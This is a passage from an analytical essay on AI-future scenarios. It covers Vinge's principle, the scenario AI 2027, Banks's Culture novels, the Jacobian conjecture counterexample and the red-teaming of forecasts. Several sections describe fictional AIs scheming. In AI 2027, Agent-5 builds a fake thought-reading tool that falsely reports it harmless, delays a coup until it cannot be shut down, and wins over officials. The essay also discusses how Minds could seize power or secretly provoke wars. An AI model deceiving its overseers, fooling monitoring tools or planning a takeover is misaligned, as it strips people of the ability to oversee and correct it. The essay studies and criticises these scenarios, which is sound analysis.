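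By September 2026, the US and Chinese governments were at least discussing the danger. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned that the race risked driving humanity "off a cliff". This counts against the claim that neither government would ever take the subject seriously. It is much weaker evidence for a deal like Plan A's, because a government can put a risk on an agenda without giving up a lead or opening a data centre to inspection.

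Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, America would risk less by moving first than the repeated game suggests, but only while Chinese companies need American research to advance.

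Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has suggested a deal that people could accept without first agreeing about AI. They would choose certain events in advance, such as a severe pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and commit to being much more open to an AI slowdown if enough of them happened. Sceptics and worriers could both sign, because each group expects to be proved right about whether the events will occur. Zvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because people have already ignored several warning signs that they once considered obvious.

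## Can an author depict a mind more intelligent than the author?

Readers can check a scenario by asking what each actor would gain by acting differently, as long as they can think of the actor's options. Many post-AGI scenarios eventually give the leading role to a superintelligence, which would see options that neither the reader nor the author has thought of.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into this problem in the 1960s. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee made highly intelligent by a link to a computer. He thought the important sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, though he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine Analog. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of Campbell's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write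 this story. Neither can anyone else."

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reached much the same conclusion about forecasting. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called this event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said writers who tried to be realistic about technology had noticed the problem first, when they felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even a story about travel between planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. Vinge himself had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event.

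Vinge still made some predictions. He argued, for example, that nobody could safely lock up a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards, because each day for the guards would give it more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. He called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also think in better ways. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence imagined only weakly superhuman minds.

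### Predicting the winner without the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the argument precisely, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a weaker player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, that player could make the same moves and play as well as Deep Blue, and so wouldn't be weaker. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move. The argument applies only where perfect play is out of reach. Someone who has mastered noughts and crosses, for example, knows that a superintelligence would never lose at it and how it would avoid losing.

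Even if the argument is right, a weaker player can predict most of a stronger player's moves, since many are obvious. But someone who guesses 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves can still lose because of the one they missed. Similarly, an author may get the routine parts of a superintelligence's plan right and still lack the step that makes it work.

A reader of the page objected that people could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. They could in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person taking one second per position would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The principle is about what a weaker player can predict in the time available.

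In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, asks what it means to believe that Kasparov plays brilliantly if you can't predict his moves. A weak chess player can only guess the best move he can see himself, so he would guess the same move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. But the weak player can still predict that Kasparov will beat the grandmaster.

*Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer who has no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random with those same probabilities. The observer's predictions for the next move are then identical for both programs, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue is also probably good for a reason the observer missed, while the same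 move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Predicting the outcome also requires a reason to think that winning is possible. The best chess program can't win with only its king left on the board, because a lone king can't give checkmate. So an author who writes that a superintelligence achieves something has to show that the achievement is possible.

### What the author can know

An author can decide what a superintelligence wants and what resources it has. Some limits also apply to any mind, however intelligent. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, even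 a superintelligence couldn't predict its path any further. It might still be excellent at pinball, because a player can use the flippers to correct the ball's path. A scenario is therefore wrong if its AI predicts a chaotic system far into the future, but not necessarily if the AI steers the system.

These limits are easier to state when the AI can act in only a few ways. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. An AI with access to factories, banks and the internet has no such boundary. An author who wants readers to judge what the AI does should say what the AI has access to.

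The author can't supply the superior thinking itself, because any plan, invention or argument in the text is one the author was able to write down. If the AI has a better plan than any person could devise, the author has to leave the plan out.

### How novelists get around it

*Spock vs Holmes* (2021) observes that a writer can easily make a character knowledgeable by looking up facts, but will find it hard to make one think better than the writer does. Extra time helps, because a novelist can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second. The result is a convincing depiction of a mind that thinks faster than the novelist, but not better.

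Detective writers can also work backwards from the solution. When Sherlock Holmes first meets Dr Watson, he sees that Watson has been in Afghanistan. Arthur Conan Doyle had already decided where Watson had been, so he could give him a suntan and an injured arm and let Holmes reason from them. Plenty of other histories would fit the same clues, and Holmes is right because Doyle chose the one he names. This is fine in a novel, but a forecaster who works backwards makes a plan look more reliable than it would be, because the story includes only obstacles that the plan can overcome.

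Another method is to show only effects. Vinge's own advice, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, was to keep minds greater than ours out of sight, or to bring them in only after a catastrophe has reduced them to our level. Banks does something similar with a game in *The Player of Games*, where readers follow the players' fortunes without ever learning the full rules. (He gives his Minds plenty of dialogue, but much less of their thinking.)

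The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published "Golem XIV" in parts in 1973 and 1981. It consists largely of lectures by a computer that the American military built as a strategist but that turned out to prefer philosophy. Golem argues, for example, that living things exist to pass on the genetic code, rather than the code existing to produce living things. Readers can judge this argument for themselves, but it is Lem's own. To explain why people can follow the lectures, Lem has Golem simplify its thoughts for them. A still more powerful machine doesn't speak to people at all, and eventually Golem falls silent too.

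Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is harder to write because the superior mind narrates it. A man with brain damage receives an experimental hormone and keeps growing more intelligent. At first readers can follow what he does, such as learning very quickly and evading the CIA. Later he designs a language for his own thoughts, and Chiang describes its purpose but prints none of it. At the end, a rival who has had the same treatment secretly prepares the narrator's mind, then destroys him with a single spoken word. Chiang explains roughly how this works, though not well enough for anyone to copy it. That is enough for a short story, but a forecast would also need evidence that a word could have such an effect on anybody.

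### How AI 2027 handles its later systems

The AI 2027 team faced a similar choice about persuasion and left out superhuman persuasion. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix that they aren't sure even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything. In the "race" ending, an AI called Agent-5 wins over the government through ordinary lobbying. It gives good advice, trades favours and supplies evidence of its trustworthiness to officials who already want to believe in it. The team argues in the appendix that this would make sense even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

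This is the soundest of the techniques for a forecast because it uses a known ability as a lower bound instead of guessing at an unknown one. If a lobbyist's methods would be enough, a mind that has those methods and better ones should do at least as well, so the reader only has to judge whether the lobbyist's methods would work.

But the lower bound doesn't cover the whole story. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, which gives correct results in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. No lobbyist could build such a tool. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is managing the loss of jobs "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", which no government has ever done. The "slowdown" ending uses almost the same sentence about a different AI. Neither ending explains how the superintelligence solves this problem, one of the hardest political problems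 in the scenario.

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player, but say the project would have lost much of its value if they had simply written that the AI finds a way to win. They therefore give reasons for the AI's choices, which are human guesses but ones a critic can dispute. Agent-4, an earlier system, doesn't try to escape from its data centre because it expects to be trusted with designing its successor. The authors list three reasons they could be wrong about this, including that controlling the successor's goals might be too difficult. Agent-5 puts off an open coup because people could still shut it down and it loses almost nothing by waiting a few years.

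Speed adds to the difficulty. Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so each copy does a century of thinking in six months. Work that takes an author two years would take one copy less than four days, and the story has 400,000 copies.

### A formula that was hard to find and easy to check

Mathematics in 2026 provided a real example of people receiving an idea they had been unable to find. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point in space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space near any point. The conjecture held that another polynomial map could then always undo the first, which would mean that no two points land in the same place.

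Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says that the Jacobian conjecture dates from 1884, in a two-dimensional version, and that well-known mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5. It fit in one social media post.

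A reader can check part of the counterexample by hand. The map's third coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and for (−1, 3/2, 13/2) it gives −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. The other two coordinates also agree, so the map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0) and has no inverse. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes somewhat longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the day of the announcement.

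A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the formula. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The map consists of three polynomials, which gives 360 adjustable coefficients, still far too few. Mathematicians worked out afterwards why the formula works. Tao's explanation builds the map from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different linear factors can be split this way in three ways, so the map sends three points to the same place. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the steps.

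In 2025 a novelist could have written that a machine refutes the Jacobian conjecture in a single post, but would have had to solve the problem to include a formula that readers could check. An author can now ask an AI for such a formula, so Campbell's "Neither can anyone else" no longer quite holds for mathematics. But this works only for results that today's AI can produce, and a scenario's superintelligence is supposed to be far more capable.

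The counterexample is also unusually easy to check, because it needs only a calculation. Even experts can overlook a mistake in a long argument, as the conjecture's failed proofs show.

### Plans that nobody can check

Political questions can't be settled by calculation, as the value of a determinant can. *Playing in the dark* describes one political dispute as a contest over legitimacy and obligation, with no solution to discover. The essay also discusses the "Whiz Kids", the young analysts whom Robert McNamara brought into the US Defense Department under President Kennedy. The record of the Vietnam deliberations shows careful reasoning at every step, but the war was still a catastrophe. A reviewer who had read those deliberations at the time could have confirmed that they were intelligent but not that the policy would work.

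Greater intelligence may still be useful in politics. Some statesmen have achieved much more than others with similar resources, and a superintelligence might do better than any of them. The essay's author can't conceive how a superintelligence would resolve the dispute. This is weak evidence that none could, because if Vinge is right, people would often fail to see the answer even if there was one. But the lack of a check does make the scenario's author's task harder, because readers couldn't tell that a political plan was brilliant just by reading it.

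Readers can still check parts of a plan. In both endings of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs propose a treaty under which the two countries gradually replace their AIs with a single jointly designed one that enforces the deal. If one side broke the treaty when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own computing infrastructure as well as the other country's. A reader can follow this mechanism and ask whether 30% would be enough. But the mechanism works only if the new AI has the goals people think it has. In the "race" ending it doesn't, and the governments, which could not check its goals before approving the plan, never notice.

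### What a reviewer can fairly demand

A reviewer can't reasonably demand the superintelligence's actual plan, since an author who could supply it would be a superintelligence too. "I can't see how it would do that" isn't a strong objection either, since nobody could see how to write down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before July 2026.

If an author may answer every objection with "the superintelligence finds a way", no objection can count against the scenario. The same answer would cover the shortage of gears for robots, the heat limit on Mercury and any Senate vote. It would also support opposite stories equally well, since a superintelligence could find a way to kill everyone or to make everyone safe. If two superintelligences want incompatible things, they can't both find a way, and the phrase doesn't determine which one does.

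The reviewer can therefore ask for a reason to think a way exists. The reason could be that people or animals already do the thing, or that a plan using known abilities would be enough. The author should also say how much time, equipment and information the AI has, and who is trying to stop it. Even a rough number helps. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as the United States did in the Second World War. A critic can compare that figure with construction times, which is impossible if the text says only that the AI builds very quickly.

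Readers can also fairly look for better moves than the ones a fictional superintelligence makes. When Deep Blue makes an odd move, observers should suspect that it has calculated something they haven't. A fictional superintelligence doesn't deserve the same trust, because a person chose its moves. If a reader can think of an easy way for the AI to get what it wants with less risk, and the author has no reason why the AI wouldn't take it, the character isn't as intelligent as the author says.

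## Do the Culture and other fictional AI utopias hold together?

Readers can judge whether a fictional society run by superior minds makes sense, even though its author can't write down those minds' thoughts. Banks's Culture is the best-known example. It doesn't make sense if its parts contradict each other, or if its people or machines have no reason to act as they do.

Nobody in the Culture uses money or has to work. Machines too simple to be conscious make everything, and Banks describes the work people still choose to do as a kind of hobby. Minds run the ships and the Orbitals. There are no written laws, only manners, which people enforce by mocking offenders or leaving them out of parties. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for life to stop him killing again. Anyone can call a vote on anything, and anyone can leave. A small organisation called Contact deals with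 other civilisations, and its secret service, Special Circumstances, does the work that the rest of the Culture finds distasteful.

### Room for thirty trillion people

Readers can check some of this plenty with arithmetic. Banks gives the Culture thirty trillion people and says an Orbital can hold up to 50 billion, so 600 Orbitals would house everyone. He also says the Earth's mass would make 1,500 Orbitals, so housing the whole population would take less than half that mass. His figures for crowding are also fairly consistent. The Culture would consider the Earth comfortable with about 3 billion people, and an Orbital has twenty times the Earth's surface, which gives 60 billion people per Orbital, close to his figure of 50 billion.

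The Orbital's spin is slightly wrong. Banks makes the ring about three million kilometres across and wants its rotation to supply both normal gravity and a day of roughly 24 hours. But a ring of that size turning once a day gives

(2π / 86,400 s)² × 1.5 billion m ≈ 7.9 m/s²,

which is only 81% of the Earth's gravity. It would have to be about 3.7 million kilometres across. Banks admitted that no material might ever be strong enough to build one anyway, and none of his plots depends on the exact width.

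### What plenty leaves scarce

In the novel *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller is about to give a concert in a stadium with limited seating. Anyone can experience a perfect virtual copy, but people want to be there in person. Alan Jacobs recounts in The New Atlantis that they end up reinventing money by trading favours for seats, such as inviting people they can't stand to dinner or even agreeing to go camping with them. The Mind in charge finds this charming. Banks clearly knew that his economy left some things scarce, since he made a joke of it.

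Status is scarce too. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, is famous for his skill, yet he cheats in a match against an adolescent girl. He also wants a woman who isn't interested in him. Jacobs concludes that perhaps no society is free of scarcity. That is strictly true, but people who miss a concert still have enough to eat, so this kind of scarcity doesn't threaten the Culture's survival.

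The Culture's material abundance relies on its citizens having modest wants. A citizen can have a private starship, though most people would think it wasteful, and parts of an Orbital have guidelines on how much flying is appropriate. In *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, Banks writes that production exceeds every reasonable demand and perhaps some unreasonable ones. But giving every citizen a private Orbital would take the matter of 20 billion Earths, so somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Good manners may settle most cases, but the Minds control the factories and can refuse the rest.

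Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market. The usual objection is that without prices, planners don't know what people want. The Minds can largely avoid this problem because they can talk to every citizen at once. Banks's other condition was that citizens help set the goals and design the plans, but the novels show much less of this.

### Why the Minds keep people

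Banks describes the people on a starship as something between passengers, pets and parasites, because the ship runs perfectly well without them. In his account, other AIs design the Minds to want to live, to seek experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own existence. He doesn't include caring about people among these traits. He thinks real AIs might well agree to help the civilisation that created them, and that their designers might be able to make this more likely, but he doesn't explain how.

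One possible explanation is trade. In the discussion of *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the Culture, a reader argued that Minds would gain by trading with people, as a productive country gains by trading with a less productive one. Another reader replied that people use resources. Suppose one person uses as many resources as one Mind. In a year the Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and the person can make one of either. If the Mind divides its time equally and the person makes a widget, they produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Two Minds that each divide their time equally produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. A Mind that cared only about output would replace the person with another Mind.

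A better defence is that people need very few resources. If all of them need less than half a planet in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion stars, even a slight fondness is reason enough for the Minds to keep them. This explains why Minds tolerate people better than why they look after them so attentively. It also requires that the fondness, which Banks takes as a premise, never disappears.

### Who could seize power?

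Banks bases his answer on the conditions of living in space. A ship or habitat supplies its own needs and can move, so a government can hardly besiege it, and destroying it also destroys whatever made it worth ruling. He concludes that states and corporations as we know them couldn't last there. The Culture has no capital to capture, and each of its largest ships carries everything the Culture knows. People who crave power can play at being emperor in elaborate games. The rare AI with a similar personality has to choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. A Mind also has a good reason not to attempt a takeover, because it would face many others as powerful as itself.

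These arrangements protect Minds better than they protect people. A person who wants to leave needs a ship, and the ship has a Mind. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen to their guests. When the people of an Orbital vote, they usually rely on the AI that runs its transport, factories and communications to carry out the decision. Banks gives every citizen, human or machine, one vote, while the sociologist Werner Binder, in *A Liberal Order Beyond Earth* (2020), describes a Mind's vote as counting for more. People couldn't enforce a vote against the Minds under either rule.

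The Minds also invented the Culture's language, Marain, to encourage certain ways of thinking, and Gurgeh's personality changes when he speaks a foreign language for long. *the culture novels as a dystopia*, an online essay, argues that readers should believe claims about the society only if events in the books confirm them, because most of the novels take the viewpoint of the Culture's own members. By that standard, contented citizens are weak evidence that the Minds rule with real consent. The Peace faction is stronger evidence, because it declared itself neutral and split off when the Culture voted to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, and the Minds didn't force it to return. The faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals.

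Banks also explains how the Culture's founders could have broken free of their old governments. He argues that a government has to defeat every rebellion, while the rebels need to win only once. This is right if the rebels can keep trying with the same chance of success each time. But suppose the first revolt has a 5% chance and each failure halves the chance of the next, because the government improves its surveillance. The chance that at least one revolt succeeds then stays below 10%, however many there are.

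The argument also applies to the Culture. A group of Minds that wanted to rule would need to succeed only once in nine thousand years. For the Culture to have at least an even chance of lasting that long, the annual risk of a takeover would have to average no more than about one in 13,000. A balance of power among the Minds might keep the risk that low, but nothing in Banks's account shows that it would.

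### Why it neither stagnates nor falls apart

Banks accepts some stagnation. New technology hardly affects daily life any more, and several generations of a family may use the same aircraft. But he describes signals that would alert the society to its faults, though somebody would still have to act on them. People can change sex, so if one sex had a better life, more people would choose it and the imbalance would expose the unfairness. If most people spent their time on drugs, this would show that something was wrong with ordinary life.

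The people most likely to demand change can also leave. Many advanced civilisations in the novels "Sublime", abandoning the physical universe for a higher form of existence. Banks told Strange Horizons that the Culture stays because leaving would be selfish while it can still do good. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* suggested that anyone who disagrees Sublimes, so only people content with a human life remain to influence the others. This would help explain why the Culture is so stable and why its people rarely try to become anything greater.

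Birth rates are a harder problem. By convention each person gives birth to one child, which keeps the population roughly level because people born male can change sex and have one too. But if a million people ignored the convention and their group doubled every century, it would number over thirty trillion within 2,500 years. In the comments on an essay by the philosopher Joseph Heath, one reader predicted that such groups would take over, and another replied that they could only if their children kept their customs. Most children in such a tolerant society might not, but over nine thousand years, one group whose children did keep them would be enough to take over.

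*Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) offers another explanation for the Culture's success. Heath observes that cultures used to spread largely because they supported strong institutions. Roman culture, for example, spread with the empire it sustained. Once machines solve the practical problems, cultures compete only on how attractive they are and how eagerly their members spread them. Contact spreads the Culture and gives its citizens a purpose. Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself, and compares it to the Borg, the half-machine beings in *Star Trek* who absorb every society they meet.

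Banks contradicts part of this. He writes that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature Cultures, and that the Culture doesn't generally encourage immigration. Heath could cite a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects that the Culture wants everyone to be like it. But after nine thousand years, a few dozen other major civilisations still share the galaxy, which counts against the idea that the Culture is irresistible. One of Heath's readers also objected that the comparison with the Borg would fit almost any society, since they all try to pass on their way of life.

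### Good intentions abroad

Chris Brown, an international relations professor, compares the Culture's interference to humanitarian intervention and the "Responsibility to Protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities (*Chris Brown on The Hydrogen Sonata*, 2012). The Culture thinks it knows best and interferes all the time, whereas *Star Trek*'s Federation forbids its crews to interfere with less advanced societies.

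Real interventions are hard to judge because the intervening state usually wants something, such as oil or a military base. Binder points out that the Culture has no material interest in other societies. It also has superhuman intelligence, so if its interventions still go wrong, the cause can't be greed or stupidity.

The Culture does make mistakes. In the history behind *Look to Windward*, the Culture's Contact section secretly backs a movement against the caste system of an alien species, the Chelgrians. Civil war breaks out and billions die. Jacobs thought either that Banks had been careless or that he meant even Minds can't foresee how people will behave in a conflict. The Strange Horizons interview supports the second reading, because Banks calls the war a case of the Culture getting it wrong.

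The interviewer asked whether such a disaster showed that the Culture was wrong to justify its interventions with statistics. Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time, and that the failure would improve the figures used for later decisions. His answer is fair if the figures are good, but they depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can observe that, and the Culture makes the estimate about its own intervention. Heath puts the casualties of the Idiran war at 851.4 billion. Binder relates that millions of citizens went into storage in protest, to be woken when the Culture could prove statistically that the war had been justified, which took hundreds of years.

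### Nothing important left to do

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Culture's citizens need to feel needed, and the Minds don't need them. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He asks whether readers would want more powerful beings around if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom without them. He would prefer people to grow more intelligent gradually until they become Minds themselves. A reader pointed out that somebody would choose to grow as fast as possible, and everyone else would then live in that person's shadow.

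Banks acknowledges the problem in *Consider Phlebas*, where he writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, and that Contact's good works are the only justification for its easy life. Yudkowsky calls this position unstable. If the citizens' lives are good, they need no outside justification, and if they aren't, helping strangers won't fix them. The Culture might also run out of strangers to help. Very few citizens work for Contact anyway, and its Minds could do the job better alone. The other citizens can feel useful only through work that someone else does. Jacobs goes further and concludes that a utopia with no internal struggles needs outside enemies.

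The best defence is that people enjoy many things without being needed or the best. They kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Banks told Strange Horizons that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. Some seek out real danger, such as Fal, a climber who lies in the snow for a day and a night with a broken leg. But the novels only partly support this defence. Gurgeh can play any game in the Culture and is bored. He recovers only when Contact sends him to the brutal Empire of Azad, where the result of a game decides who rules.

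### Star Trek and the people who still work

People in *Star Trek*'s Federation don't have this problem, because they repair the engines and command the ships themselves. Manu Saadia's book *Trekonomics* (2016) tries to explain how they manage without money. Machines called replicators make food, clothes and other small goods on demand. People work for prestige or out of civic duty, and a court would probably take a replicator away from anyone who charged the neighbours to use it.

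In *Star Trek As Fantasy* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson reviews Manu Saadia's *Trekonomics* and objects that replicators need energy, materials and upkeep, and can't make a starship. The Federation therefore still has to decide who works where and which ships to build, and Saadia never explains how it does so without prices. Saadia's model for rewarding work is the prestige that mathematicians give one another, but Hanson replies that academics often neglect useful problems because they offer little chance to show off. Econlib (2017) adds Paul Krugman's point that people spend only about 30% of their income on goods, and replicators don't provide the services that account for the rest.

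A reader of the Econlib article answered that incentives don't have to be money. A young officer may accept a posting to a miserable outpost for a better chance of commanding a ship one day. Such incentives can explain why someone takes the job, but not how the Federation decides whether the outpost is worth having.

The Culture handles this better because its machines provide services as well as goods, and its Minds do the planning. *Star Trek* keeps its people useful by making its machines oddly weak. Hanson notes that nobody on the show hands an important job to faster, more capable robots. Banks lets the machines do everything they plausibly could, and his people lose their sense of purpose as a result. An author who wants people to do essential work in a world with superintelligence has to explain why the machines don't do it.

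### Purpose in a solved world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which combines philosophy with fiction through a week of lectures by a character named Bostrom. He assumes that technology has reached its limits and that people have solved the problems of safety and government, then asks what they would do in such a world. Because he starts from these assumptions, he can't show that this world would be stable, and he doesn't try to.

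Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, machines do all the jobs and people fill their time with leisure. In the deep kind, leisure also loses much of its practical purpose. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill gives the same fitness, or to shop if a machine can predict what they'll like better than they can. This weakens Yudkowsky's proposal, because sending the Minds away while keeping their technology would still leave people with little they had to do for themselves.

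Bostrom argues that plenty of value would remain. People could have intense pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they set themselves or take from others and must pursue through their own effort. Heath thinks a hobby can't give a life meaning, because a person could stop and nothing would change. But stopping would matter for some chosen goals. If someone promises a dying friend to learn a piece of music and play it at the funeral, a machine can't keep the promise for them. Still, some people want to prevent real disasters, and in a safe world they could only be deceived into thinking they had done so.

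### The Culture as a goal

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among Banks's declared admirers. In 2018, Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Banks despised American libertarianism and pointed out that the Culture has no money or private property.

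Anyone who wanted to build the Culture would need to know how it began, which Banks leaves out. He says the founding was troubled and too complicated to relate, and he doubted that human beings could achieve anything similar without changing their genes. The Culture's wrong gravity and its black market in concert tickets matter much less, and a planner could ignore them.

The character of the Minds would matter most. A planner would need to know how to make an AI kind, how to tell whether it is, and what to do if it isn't. Banks answers the last question by having other Minds step in. In *Excession*, a group of Minds tricks a cruel species into starting a war so that the Culture has an excuse to crush it, and other Minds uncover the plot.

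The Minds can keep one another in check only if they don't all fail together. Suppose there are a thousand of them and each has a 1% chance of turning bad. If the failures are independent, about ten turn bad and the other 990 can stop them. If all thousand share a design flaw that has a 1% chance of turning them bad together, there is the same chance that nobody is left to stop them. The Culture's AIs have designed one another for thousands of years, which makes a shared flaw easier to imagine.

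The plotters in *Excession* meant well, and so did the Minds who caused the Chelgrian war. Well-meaning rulers can still do terrible harm when they act in secret and the people they harm can't stop them. At the end of *Look to Windward*, a Culture assassin tortures a Chelgrian to death with no witnesses, and Jacobs can find no reason for the cruelty. The Chelgrians had no court that could try the Culture for the war, and they learned who had caused it because the Culture chose to tell them.

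## What does hostile criticism find in a published scenario?

A scenario meant to guide governments needs critics early. Red-teaming means appointing or inviting people to attack a scenario to find its faults. The AI Futures Project has tried several forms of it, including paying a consultant to criticise drafts of Plan A and running dozens of role-played exercises.

On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project also promises prizes of $100 for finding an error in AI 2027, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Prizes like these favour pointing out faults that are quick to prove, such as a wrong number, over describing a future that nobody had thought of, which takes weeks. The team also decides who has earned a prize.

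Bets with outside judges avoid that problem. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues bet Diego Basch $100 at even odds that AI would reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet the team that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right. The team only had to think its chance of winning was above one in nine to accept those odds, so the bet doesn't show that it was very confident.

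### What if Agent-4 had noticed?

The easiest form of red-teaming is to change one assumption and follow the consequences. In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain catches its most capable system, Agent-4, pursuing its own goals, and a committee locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. Wei Dai, a reader, asked why Agent-4 let this happen. Agent-4 knew the techniques for detecting misaligned AI, and its security work might have let it read the staff's discussions.

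Kokotajlo had considered the objection while writing. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that anyone who expects Agent-4 to win by persuasion can read that story in the "race" ending and treat the question as an objection to the slowdown ending. This concedes a lot, because the hopeful ending then depends on people keeping a secret from a machine that guards their network.

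Another reader, Gatlen, asked why a Chinese company stays close behind OpenBrain while other American companies drop out of the story. The authors attributed the Americans' absence to small leads becoming huge when progress is very fast, but that should apply to the Chinese company too. In the story, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, which helps explain the difference. Gatlen's objection still has some force, because American rivals could catch up by hiring OpenBrain's staff and studying its products.

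### The paid critic

The best-documented case of red-teaming is *Selective Optimism*, an essay Richard Ngo published alongside Plan A in July 2026. The podcast Manifold introduces Ngo as an independent researcher formerly on OpenAI's governance team. He had been a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project for a year, mostly criticising its scenario and suggesting improvements. The project's team acted on some of his objections and asked him to publish the rest.

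Ngo's first complaint is that Plan A mixes forecast and recommendation, so readers can't tell whether an event is in the story because the authors want it or because they think nothing better is feasible. His main example is the ending. Alignment, the work of making AIs want what people intend them to want, becomes a science in 2038. People begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand them control of the world in 2040. Ngo wants a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand or consent to this one in time. The authors may agree but think a slower one is impossible. He also worries that people who favour caution have made slower progress look politically unrealistic by depicting "five centuries in five years".

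Thomas Larsen, who led the project, answered by pointing to a supplement that separates aspiration from realism. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that its authors would prefer a slower handover. Ngo had advised them to delete every date after the deal. He has a point, since Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, which makes 2040 only an illustration. But without dates, nobody could check whether the depicted robots and power plants could exist in time. It would be better to keep the dates and mark the ones that can slip.

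Ngo also thinks the scenario gives too little attention to domestic politics. He expects AI to disrupt the United States and China so much that their leaders become cautious well before superintelligence. Republicans remember a decade of social media censorship, Democrats fear entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of its own population. He makes a related objection to the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives this objection some support, reporting evidence that the American story of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's aims.

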